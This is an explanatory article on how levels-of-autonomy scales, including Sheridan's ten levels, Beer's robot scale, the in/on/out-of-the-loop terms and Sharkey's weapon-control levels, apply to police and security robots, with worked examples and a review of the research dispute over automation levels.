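# Levels-of-autonomy scales applied to police and security robots

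## What are police and security robots, and what does it mean to call one autonomous?

Police and security robots are machines that police forces, security companies and property owners use to patrol, watch, inspect and, in rare cases, apply force. A person steers some of them by remote control throughout, while others find their own way around a car park all night. The people who build, buy, study and regulate these machines often describe them by a level of autonomy, meaning a step on a scale that runs from full human control to none, or by whether a human is "in the loop". Most of these scales come from other fields, such as underwater vehicles, weapons and cars. A single level is convenient but may not describe everything a police robot does, because the robot may do one job alone while an officer does the next by hand.

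### The machines

Police first used robots for bomb disposal. Bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and the robots spread more widely in the early 2000s, the roboticist Robin Murphy says in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). Most of these robots are small vehicles on wheels or tracks, often with an arm. Four-legged robots can climb stairs and, with an arm, open doors. The best known is Spot, a 75-pound robot from Boston Dynamics, which more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had by late 2025.

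Wheeled patrol robots move around car parks, stations and shopping centres with cameras running. Knightscope has won and lost more of these contracts than any other firm. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* counts at least 21 security-robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 have ended. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are still considering driverless patrol cars, which would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the department's crime centre, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026).

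Drones are flying robots. Since 2018 the police of Chula Vista, California, have launched them from the roof of their headquarters towards emergency calls, a practice called "drone as first responder". An armed sentry is a weapon joined to sensors that guards a place, either from a fixed mount or on a moving robot. The four-legged Vision 60 is the closest machine to an armed sentry that suppliers offer to American law enforcement. Its maker, Ghost Robotics, has exhibited it with a weapon for military use, but CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a brief from a US centre that evaluates police technology, found no state or local force that had adopted it.

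These machines all sense the world, process what they sense and act on the world in response. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) borrows this definition of a robot from the law professor Ryan Calo. In a patrol robot, cameras and laser scanners collect data. Software uses the data to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then picks a course. The motors carry out that course, which changes what the sensors detect, and the cycle repeats.

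The definition is deliberately broad. It covers remotely piloted drones and surgical systems, and *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) points out that it could even cover a program that shops online. ISO (2021), the international standards body, is stricter. Its vocabulary requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy", defined as the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and current state, without human intervention. Read literally, this means some well-known police robots might not count as robots. In July 2016, police in Dallas strapped a pound of plastic explosive to a Remotec F-5, a bomb-disposal machine, and used it to kill a man who had shot and killed five officers. The F-5 was under remote control and, as Joh notes, could not make its own decisions. People still called it a robot, and it would make little sense to exclude it.

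### Automation, autonomy and remote control

People often use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably, but roboticists distinguish between them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as the broad category, covering any technology that reduces or removes human involvement in a task. Designers of an automated machine usually foresee the variations it will meet and build in the responses. They may also arrange its surroundings, as in a factory where every part reaches the welding robot at the right place and time. Autonomy is the part of automation that involves active decision-making in surroundings that haven't been arranged for the machine.

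Raleigh's proposed cars would need both automation and autonomy. Repeating a preset route is automation. Getting around a van that has stopped across the route takes autonomy, because the car must detect the van, estimate the gap and choose a path that no one set in advance. This is a modest decision. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. If that account is right, the robot made a choice about its path. It made no judgement about crime or suspicion, and the ability to choose a path autonomously does not give a robot the ability to make those judgements autonomously.

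A robot's autonomy also depends on what the person does. Isaacs and his co-authors place police robots along a spectrum, using terms from a 2014 framework by the robotics researcher Jenay Beer and colleagues. At one end is teleoperation, in which a person continuously controls a machine from a distance. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* describes a 2024 case in Lubbock, Texas, in which people made every decision. Police used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself, and when he fled the room, operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down.

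Assisted teleoperation comes next, with a person steering and the machine helping. Police mostly use Spot this way. The operator holds a tablet that resembles a game controller and watches live video, while the robot's sensors handle navigation and mapping. CJTTEC adds that a four-legged robot can get past some unexpected obstacles by itself but may need its operator to take it around something as large as a car. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a robotics paper on driving robots over rough ground, distinguishes direct teleoperation from a "safeguarded" form in which the machine may reject a command or force a stop, and the operator cannot override the limit. An officer using the safeguarded form is still teleoperating the robot but no longer has the final say over where it goes.

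In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while the machine works out the detailed actions. *A Collaborative Approach for Surface Inspection Using Aerial Robots and Computer Vision* describes this arrangement for inspection drones, in which the operator specifies the area and how to search it, then observes while the drone flies and reports back. The police equivalent is a drone patrol along a preset route, for which DJI and DroneDeploy have written software. An officer who sets the route, follows the flight and can redirect the drone is supervising it. In what Isaacs and his co-authors call executive control, which is further along the spectrum, the operator gives a high-level goal and the robot carries it out. Their example is a patrol robot that makes its rounds without human supervision.

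These categories overlap, partly because a robot has more than one control loop. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a quadrotor drone runs its flight controller about 200 times a second, its object detection about 30 times and its route planner about 10. A person can't make adjustments 200 times a second, so even a drone that an officer flies "manually" balances itself, and the officer's stick movements guide the flight controller rather than directly controlling the motors. Teleoperation and supervisory control differ in how often the person steps in and how much detail each instruction contains.

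### Four functions

A police or security robot's work divides into four functions. Movement is getting from place to place. Detection is noticing something and recognizing what it is, such as a face, a number plate or a person in a closed area. Selection is deciding which person or thing to act on. Force is physical action against that target, from grabbing to shooting. Detection can happen without selection. For example, software that flags forty people in a closed-off square has detected them, but a person or machine still has to decide which of them to approach.

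The functions are also distinct from sensing, thinking and acting. Movement alone requires all three, since the robot has to see the kerb, plan around it and turn its wheels.

The Chinese patrol robot AnBot shows that a robot's functions can be automated separately. In Joh's description, it patrols independently but grabs people with its mechanical arm, or uses its "electrically charged riot control tool", only on a remote operator's command. A designer could handle detection and selection in several ways without changing how the robot moves or uses force. An officer could do both by watching the video. Face-recognition software, which some police robots already carry, could take over detection while the officer still chose whom to seize. The software could also pick the target from among its matches, leaving the officer only the command to act. Conversely, a person could drive the robot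 by joystick while its software did all the recognising. It is even technically possible for a sensor to trigger the shock tool while a person drives, though few police chiefs would want this.

A newer Chinese deployment divides the work between robots and officers differently. In May 2026 the city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty, and People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes one working an evening rush hour across the junction from a human officer. Popa (2026) reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the robots direct cars and spot violations, but human officers handle enforcement.

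### One robot, several positions

Isaacs and his co-authors saw part of this difficulty in their own spectrum. They observe that a given robot might be teleoperated in some cases, navigate with human supervision in others and patrol unsupervised in still others. Industrial customers, for example, have Spot check for gas leaks and inspect equipment on its own, and Calo told Kelly that it can learn to run missions without a teleoperator. The police forces in CJTTEC's brief, however, mostly steer it by hand. Spot's level of autonomy therefore depends on who is using it and where.

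That observation concerns Spot on different occasions, so a scale could cover it by rating each mode of use separately. AnBot is harder to rate because it moves by itself and, at the same time, a person controls its use of force. Rating its patrol as one mode would still blur the difference between how its wheels and its arm are controlled. Isaacs and colleagues do not try to resolve this, and they report that scholars disagree about how to define autonomy, whether its level matters for regulation and whether the concept suits robots at all.

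A robot can also do less in practice than it is capable of doing. New York City announced that a Knightscope K5 would autonomously patrol the Times Square subway station. According to Governing, observers rarely saw the robot leave its charging pad to patrol during the trial, and rarely saw it without a human companion. The K5 was "autonomous" in the vendor's sense, but the word was nearly useless as a description of what happened in the station.

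### Who uses the word, and for what

Vendors use the word "autonomous" to sell robots. Knightscope calls its products "Autonomous Security Robots", and in the brochure *It’s All About the Results!* (2026) the phrase appears alongside clients' crime figures. The company also markets security in seven numbered levels, which do not measure autonomy. Level five is a human supervisor, "the accountable human in the loop", and level seven is bringing in the police. A vendor may also find it useful to deny autonomy. When Ghost Robotics showed its armed Vision 60, its chief executive said the weapon had no autonomy or artificial intelligence and needed a human operator to trigger it.

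Police use the vocabulary for planning and, it seems, for reassurance. CJTTEC tells forces that most agencies with four-legged robots keep a human in the loop, and the same document discusses public fear of armed machines at length.

Lawmakers have focused more on weapons than on levels of autonomy. A Massachusetts bill that did not pass would have banned weaponized robots and drones, including for police. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, saying officers must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". A New York bill also covers unarmed police robots that might cause injury. As Governing describes them, none of the three bills bases its rules on how autonomous a robot is. The Policing Project at New York University's law school, where Isaacs works, mentions autonomy in its proposed rules only to require that a human oversee a robot's interactions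 and answer for them even if the robot moves by itself.

*ARC* (2026) proposes a licensing system for robots of all kinds that grades them from A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (open autonomy) and ties permissions to the grade. A robot that physically assists people could go no higher than A2, under live supervision, and no A5 robot could be approved. Because permissions would depend on the grade, it matters a great deal which of the robot's functions the grade describes.

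Most research uses "autonomous" loosely. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers that mention autonomy and found that 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", without stating or implying a definition. Another 235 defined it or implied a definition, most often as the extent to which a robot runs without a human operator. This loose usage can make findings appear to conflict. One study found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy rises and another found that they trust it less, but Kim and colleagues think both may be right, because the first seems to have measured the absence of human intervention and the second the robot's mental abilities. ISO's draft for the next edition of its vocabulary refers to evaluating the degree of autonomy "for a particular application", which is narrower than grading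 a whole machine.

Three families of scales describe a robot's autonomy more exactly than the word "autonomous" does. The oldest is the levels of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank introduced in the late 1970s for underwater teleoperation, as *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* recounts. Another comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and distinguishes between a human in, on and out of the loop. The third is the set of driving levels for cars from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

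## What do Sheridan's ten levels measure, and do they predict how people perform?

The oldest of the three scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors, for jobs such as finding and recovering objects. Divers were reaching depths where this work became too dangerous, and no one could yet build a robot to do it alone. Sheridan and Verplank, who worked at MIT, favoured supervisory control as a middle course.

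T. L. Brooks, who was writing a thesis in the same laboratory, was building a system of this kind. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the robot's hand on the nut and recorded the position. The computer then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the force on the arm rose above a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer turned it again. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the stick.

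The operator picks the nut and the computer works out when it is free, so it is hard to say which of them does this job. The usual guide at the time was of little help, because a designer who followed it would give each job to either a person or a machine. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, traces the guide to 1951, when a committee planning American air traffic control listed what people do better and what machines do better. The ten levels added ways to divide a job between the two.

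### The ten levels

Most people know the scale from a shorter version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 and that Cummings reprints. The right-hand column below applies each level to an invented case of deciding whether a patrol robot should follow someone its camera has picked up in a closed yard.

| Level | What the computer does | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
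| 1 | Offers no assistance; the human takes all decisions and actions | A guard watches the video, decides and drives the robot |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every response: follow, speak, call police, ignore |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | The screen lists two |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends following |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the human approves | The robot follows once the guard presses "yes" |
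| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto, then executes | The robot follows after ten seconds unless the guard presses "no" |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The robot follows and sends the guard an alert |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The guard finds out by opening the log |
| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer decides to | The guard gets an alert only if the software rates the event as serious |
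| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The robot follows, and the guard cannot call it off |

Levels 4 to 7 matter most for police, because over this range the system goes from giving advice to acting without permission. At level 4, a guard gets a recommendation but still has to drive the robot. At level 5, the robot carries out the recommendation once the guard presses a button. This is quicker, but the guard loses the minute or so of driving in which they might have noticed that a suspected intruder was a cleaner.

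Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the guard does nothing, though the two screens could look almost identical. At level 5 the robot stays where it is, but at level 6 it goes, so a guard who is on the phone or cannot make out the picture has in effect agreed.

Level 6 also has no minimum time for the veto. Both a one-second window at the end of a night shift and a five-minute window with a supervisor on the line would count as level 6. Cummings puts the lag between a person's brain and muscles at about half a second, and notes that people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. The 1978 wording required the computer to inform the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but by 2000 the wording had changed to a "restricted" time.

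At level 7 the person hears about the action afterwards. How much this matters depends on what the robot has done. A guard can call back a robot that has followed someone across a car park, but can only send help if the robot has given someone an electric shock. Both cases are level 7, which is one reason the roboticist Noel Sharkey later drew up separate levels for weapons.

Cummings reads the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less about how the person and the computer work together. This fits levels 1 to 7 well. From 7 to 9, however, the computer's authority stays the same, and only how much the person finds out changes. The scale therefore combines control over a decision with knowledge of it, so the one-level steps from 4 to 5 and from 8 to 9 represent different kinds of change.

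### What the short version lost

The 1978 table covered a single elementary decision from start to finish. For each level, separate columns listed what the human and the computer do, using simple verbs: get the options, select an action, approve it, start it, or tell the other side what was done. At level 5, for example, the computer gets the options and selects one, the human approves it, and the computer starts the action.

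The short version reduces each row to a line about the computer. It no longer shows separately who gathered the options, which matters because an officer who picks from a computer's list can choose only what is on it. It also omits the rule that the scale applies to one decision at a time, which made it easier for people to rate a whole machine with a single number.

Even the definition of level 1 changed between 1978 and 2000. In the 1978 version, the human did the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out, which describes most remote-controlled robots quite well. Under the 2000 wording, the computer offers no assistance, which would exclude almost all police robots, since even a drone that an officer flies by hand balances itself.

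Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Cummings says that no one intended them as rigid design criteria. She thinks they were useful because they gave engineers, most of whom had no training in how people work with machines, a language for discussing different designs.

### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens shortened the table and also divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation. In a hospital, a monitor can flag abnormal symptoms, a program can use them to make a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and a pump can deliver the drug. The diagnosis can be fully automated while the doctor still chooses the treatment.

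For a robot looking for a suspect, the stages correspond fairly well to three of the four functions. Detection covers the first two stages. A camera that turns towards movement by itself automates information acquisition, and face-recognition software automates analysis. Selection is the decision stage, and force is the action stage, at least when the action is to grab or shoot someone.

Movement does not belong to a single stage, since even driving around a kerb involves all four. Neither does force, because a robot has to locate a wrist before its arm can grip it. A full description of a police robot would therefore need the four stages for each function, or up to sixteen entries.

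### Beer's scale for robots

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers designed their 2014 scale specifically for robots, and Isaacs and his co-authors took their spectrum for police robots from it. To place a robot, one first picks a task and considers how critical it is and how complicated the surroundings are. One then identifies who does the sensing, the planning and the acting, which may be the human, the robot or both. That split and a short description of each level give the robot's place on a ten-point scale. Finally, one considers how the choice might affect the people involved, including their workload and their trust in the robot.

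The ten points are:

1. Manual: the human does everything.
2. Teleoperation: the human plans and controls, and the robot helps to carry out the action.
3. Assisted teleoperation: the human plans and controls, but the robot senses its surroundings and may intervene.
4. Batch processing: the human sets the plan and the robot carries it out.
5. Decision support: both produce plans, the human chooses one and the robot carries it out.
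6. Shared control with human initiative: the robot does the task, and the human watches and may step in with new goals.
7. Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the task and asks for help when it has difficulty.
8. Executive control: the human gives a general goal and the robot does the rest.
9. Supervisory control: the robot does the whole task, and the human monitors it continuously and can override it.
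10. Full autonomy: the robot does the whole task without human intervention.

"Supervisory control" is narrower here than in Sheridan's work. Brooks's operator, who wrote out the steps for removing a nut, would be at point 4. Several neighbouring points, including both kinds of shared control, split sensing, planning and acting in the same way, so readers have to tell them apart by their verbal descriptions, which depend on who takes the initiative.

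The order is debatable in places. A patrol robot under executive control may run all night with no one watching, yet it ranks below a robot under supervisory control, which someone watches the whole time. Beer and her co-authors rank the supervised robot higher because it makes the plan itself. A police chief worried about unattended robots might reverse the two. Kim and colleagues later separated kinds of autonomy without putting them all on one scale. Their taxonomy distinguishes how much people are involved before the robot starts running from its physical and cognitive autonomy while running.

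### Scoring a bomb-disposal robot

A simple police robot can show how the three scales differ. Suppose an officer drives a tracked bomb-disposal robot along a corridor towards an abandoned bag, watching live video and steering with a joystick. A range sensor measures the distance to walls and furniture, and software stops the robot if it comes within 20 centimetres of one. At the bag, the officer looks through the camera, decides without the software's help that the bag may hold a bomb, and fires a jet of water from the robot's arm to break it apart.

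On Sheridan's ten-level scale, firing the water jet is level 1, or as close to it as a remote-controlled machine gets, because the officer decides and pulls the trigger. Choosing the route along the corridor is also level 1.

A robot's automatic stop before a wall is harder to score. If the screen flashes a warning and the officer has a moment to cancel the stop, the stop is level 6. If the robot stops and then displays a message, it is level 7. In "safeguarded" teleoperation, where the officer cannot override the limit, it is close to level 10, because the computer decides and ignores the officer, though only when the officer's command would drive the robot into a wall.

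No single number describes the whole robot well. A rating of 1 leaves out its collision avoidance, while a 7 includes it but suggests that the robot deals with bombs by itself. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman thought such scales were most useful when applied to one subtask at a time, according to *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction research.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands the task to the other. The ten levels suit trading much better, because they describe one side making a decision and the other approving it, vetoing it or hearing about it. A single level therefore doesn't fully describe even the subtask of driving, which the officer and the collision-avoidance software share.

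The four stages need at least two columns, one for the drive and one for the bag. "Low" here means that the machine helps, and "high" means that it does the work by itself.

| Stage | Driving to the bag | Dealing with the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High for distances, which the sensor measures by itself; low for the video, since the officer points the camera | Low: the officer points the camera |
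| Analysing it | High for obstacles; manual for everything else in the corridor | Manual: the officer judges whether it is a bomb |
| Deciding | High for stopping; manual for the route | Manual |
| Acting | High for braking; low for steering, where the motors follow the joystick | Low: the arm follows the officer's controls |

This is much more informative. All the automation is in the first column, which makes it clear that the robot doesn't decide what to blow up. But every cell in that column has two entries, because avoiding a collision is a small task inside the larger one of driving. One could split the column again, but it isn't obvious where to stop. The table also doesn't show how well the software works, so a sensor that misses glass doors gets the same "high" as one that detects them every time.

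On Beer's scale, driving is assisted teleoperation (point 3), because the human and robot share the sensing and acting while the human does the planning. The framework's own example of this point is a robot that steers away when its user drives too close to an obstacle. Handling the bag is ordinary teleoperation (point 2). An advantage of these labels is that they match how most officers would describe the robot.

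Sheridan's levels don't specify who has the final say. The robot is at point 3 whether or not the officer can override the stop, but being able to do so would be the most important fact about the controls if the corridor were on fire and the only way out were through a flimsy partition. The scale also doesn't distinguish between software that keeps the robot away from a chair and software that keeps its arm away from a person.

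*Autonomy* describes a different measure, "neglect tolerance", which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it needs attention. With the same software, the bomb-disposal robot can be ignored for a few seconds while it is driving and perhaps an hour once it has parked beside the bag. The measure helps with planning staff time, but a long neglect tolerance may only mean that the robot is idle.

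### Do people perform worse at higher levels?

Levels can describe a machine, and engineers hoped they would also predict how people perform, so that a designer could look up the best level for a job. The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level within a stage, automation of a later stage, or both.

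The experiments used tasks ranging from air traffic control to finding faults in a simulated plant, and few were published with effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues therefore converted the results to rankings and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a rise in the other quantity, −1 if every step up goes with a fall, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

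| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Onnasch and colleagues measured it partly through mistakes, such as following bad advice from the software without noticing it was bad.

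More automation helped people as long as it worked, but when it broke down and they had to take over, those who had relied on more of it tended to do worse. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The evidence for the benefit is much firmer than the evidence for the harm, which only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found. Results on workload were also mixed. With more automation, it fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose sharply in two.

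The drop seemed steepest between automation that only supplies or analyses information and automation that helps choose the action. In the six experiments that compared them, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions yourself keeps you aware of the situation, and that you lose this awareness when software chooses for you. Where people must be able to take over, they advise keeping them involved in both choosing and carrying out actions.

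For police, this would put the important boundary between detection and selection. Software that outlines every person in a video would be safer than software that recommends whom to stop. The idea is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A complete breakdown is also fairly obvious, whereas a face-recognition program that matches the wrong man keeps running and gives the officer no signal to take over.

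In the experiment closest to police robots, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm, both in routine conditions and when things went wrong. Onnasch and colleagues included what seems to be the same experiment, then unpublished, among the 18 they analyzed, and it showed the strongest pattern. With each increase in automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse. An operator working a bomb-disposal arm might well face the same trade-off.

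The meta-analysis also cannot rank some pairs of robots. Suppose one robot recognises faces without help but leaves the choice of whom to stop entirely to the officer, while another only helps with recognition but also suggests whom to stop. The first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, and the second has a lower level at a later stage. Onnasch and colleagues say that one cannot rank such a pair because no one knows how many levels at one stage equal a step to the next. None of their 18 experiments involved this comparison, which police buyers will often face.

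### The dispute over the evidence

A special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* made the disagreement public. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University accepted in the opening article that experiments on levels conflict with one another, and he wanted to improve the levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) restates his proposal that researchers should describe how people actually respond to different levels and use this to build more detailed frameworks for designers.

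Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, replied that it might be time to abandon the levels. In twenty years of running realistic simulations of complex industrial work, they had found such models of little use for predicting what operators would do. Their main complaint about the meta-analysis was that only four of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

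The pattern mostly disappears in those four experiments. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any measure, and military personnel directing several drones showed no effect on routine performance or situation awareness. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, but the military personnel working outside their expertise performed worse, even when the automation was working. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Automation did not affect routine performance or workload, and situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the predicted effect.

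They concede that the levels may give useful predictions for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours. Onnasch and colleagues had found that participants' experience did not change the trade-off, but this was a weak test because the sample included so few professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is little evidence on professionals, but there is too little to settle the question either way. Of the four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured what happened when people had to take over after a breakdown. The results Jamieson and Skraaning gave for the nuclear operators also left this out. The more worrying half of the lumberjack effect had therefore had almost no test among professionals, and one null result can't show that it is absent.

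The objection to the levels as descriptions is stronger, because it comes from people who tried to use them. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written pilot policies around a simple ranked list of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that do not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on the levels asked whether anyone present found them useful, and no one said yes. A police robot with separate settings for navigation, obstacle avoidance and face recognition also has combinations that do not fit a single ranking.

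Kaber had defended the levels partly because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to give designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that keeping it discourages people from looking for a better one. They also doubt that finer levels would help, because they suspect the concept itself is at fault. Their second point is fair, but whether the levels are handy depends on what one wants from them. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is worth writing into a police policy even if it doesn't predict an officer's workload.

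Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, was more optimistic, arguing that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The dispute sharpened after Jamieson and Skraaning published a fuller study of professional operators that again found little sign of the trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) objected that the study had too little statistical power, measured some things poorly and played down what the expert operators themselves reported. Jamieson and Skraaning responded again, and in 2024 researchers were still arguing about how to define an automation failure.

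None of the 18 experiments used police officers. A police force could learn more about how its operators would cope with a collision-avoidance failure by switching that feature off without warning during a training exercise than by looking up the robot's level.

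## What do "in", "on" and "out of the loop" mean for an armed sentry?

An armed sentry watches a place and can shoot at whoever enters it. The loop terms describe who decides whether to shoot. They cover only that kind of decision and have three positions, whereas Sheridan's scale has ten and could apply to any decision. This makes them easy to remember, and most people who argue about armed robots use them.

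### Where the terms come from

The usual definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the group wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without human input or interaction.

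Suppose a sentry gun at a fence has detected someone climbing over. With a guard in the loop, the gun does not fire until the guard orders it to. With a guard on the loop, it fires unless the guard stops it. With the guard out of the loop, it fires and no one can prevent it in time.

These definitions cover only two of the four functions, selection and force. A gun that patrols the fence on rails and finds every intruder without help still has a human in the loop if a guard must order each shot. If a gun bolted to a concrete post shoots at whatever it detects, the human is out of the loop.

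Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for both out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons but thought that oversight would fail if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. The quality of supervision was a concern from the start, although none of the three definitions mentions it.

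*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the oldest of the terms, "human in the loop", to American engineering work on missile fire control in the 1950s, where the human was one component of a control system. Two researchers of the time, Birmingham and Taylor, wanted the operator's job to be no more complex than a simple amplifier's, and Birmingham wanted to replace the person with a mechanical part wherever feasible. Engineers then saw a human in the loop as a source of error to design around, whereas officials now offer one as a reassurance.

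Anderson and Fort found around ten meanings of "in the loop" in later use, including training an algorithm and being involved in some way. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission added another, under which a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system. That could describe a guard who must approve each shot or one who may veto it, so it blurs the most important distinction for an armed sentry.

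### The Pentagon's categories

The US military's main rules on the subject are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive uses its own terms for three categories of weapon, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches to the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the individuals or specific groups that an operator has selected, which is close to having a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, so the operator is on the loop.

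The word "groups" matters for sentries. A guard might tell a gun at dusk to shoot anyone who enters the strip between two fences before dawn. The guard has made a decision, but not about any particular person. The Pentagon's examples of a specific group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security infers that a class as broad as "any hostile soldier" might not be specific enough, though the Pentagon has never made clear how narrow a group must be. On that reading, the guard's order would not make the gun semi-autonomous. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, the gun's status is debatable, because the order is a human command of some kind.

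The directive also requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous mode. The exemption for supervised weapons that defend a fixed installation covers only "materiel targets", such as incoming rockets. A sentry gun meant to fire on people by itself, even in just one of its modes, would therefore need senior approval.

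The current wording may not last. It took effect in January 2023 and was still the latest version in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego doubted whether the timetable left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops and allies. Readers who rely on the categories may need to check the date of the text.

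The directive governs only the Department of Defense and does not apply to unarmed machines. It does not cover police forces, or the South Korean and Israeli forces that use the best-known sentries.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted a scale that would show whether the person involved could make a considered decision. In a book chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016), he proposed using levels of supervisory control instead of the terms autonomy and semi-autonomy. The levels appear in his short guide for diplomats, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He adapted them from the same body of research that produced Sheridan's table.

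The last two columns below match each of his levels to the loop terms and to the nearest of the ten levels.

| Sharkey's level | His verdict | Human's place | Of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | In the loop | 1 |
| 2. Software lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | In the loop | 2 or 3 |
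| 3. Software selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | In the loop | 5 |
| 4. Software selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable | On the loop | 6 |
| 5. Software selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable | Out of the loop | 7 to 10 |

The first three levels all have a human in the loop, yet Sharkey accepts one, has doubts about another and rejects the third. A defence ministry could therefore keep a promise to have a human in the loop and still field a weapon that he considers unacceptable. The Pentagon's terms don't capture these differences either. Sharkey would say that software selects the target at level 3, but the department would probably count the operator's approval as selection and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

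Sharkey rejects level 3 for a psychological reason. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. The fast way comes first, and it leads them to jump to conclusions without considering what evidence is missing. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and notices the wolf that is after his goats. An operator who only has to approve a computer's choice of target may never make that check, because people tend to accept what software suggests. Sharkey thinks this tendency, called automation bias, could also spoil level 2 if the software ranks its list of targets, since a busy operator may just take the one at the top.

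Level 1 requires the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, notice any change since the planning, take an active part, have time to weigh the likely harm and be able to call off the attack quickly. A soldier who aims a remote gun by joystick, sees the street through one narrow camera and has three seconds to decide meets few of these conditions, even though no software has chosen anything. This soldier would still count as "in the loop" without qualification, and the arrangement would be level 1 in Sheridan's table.

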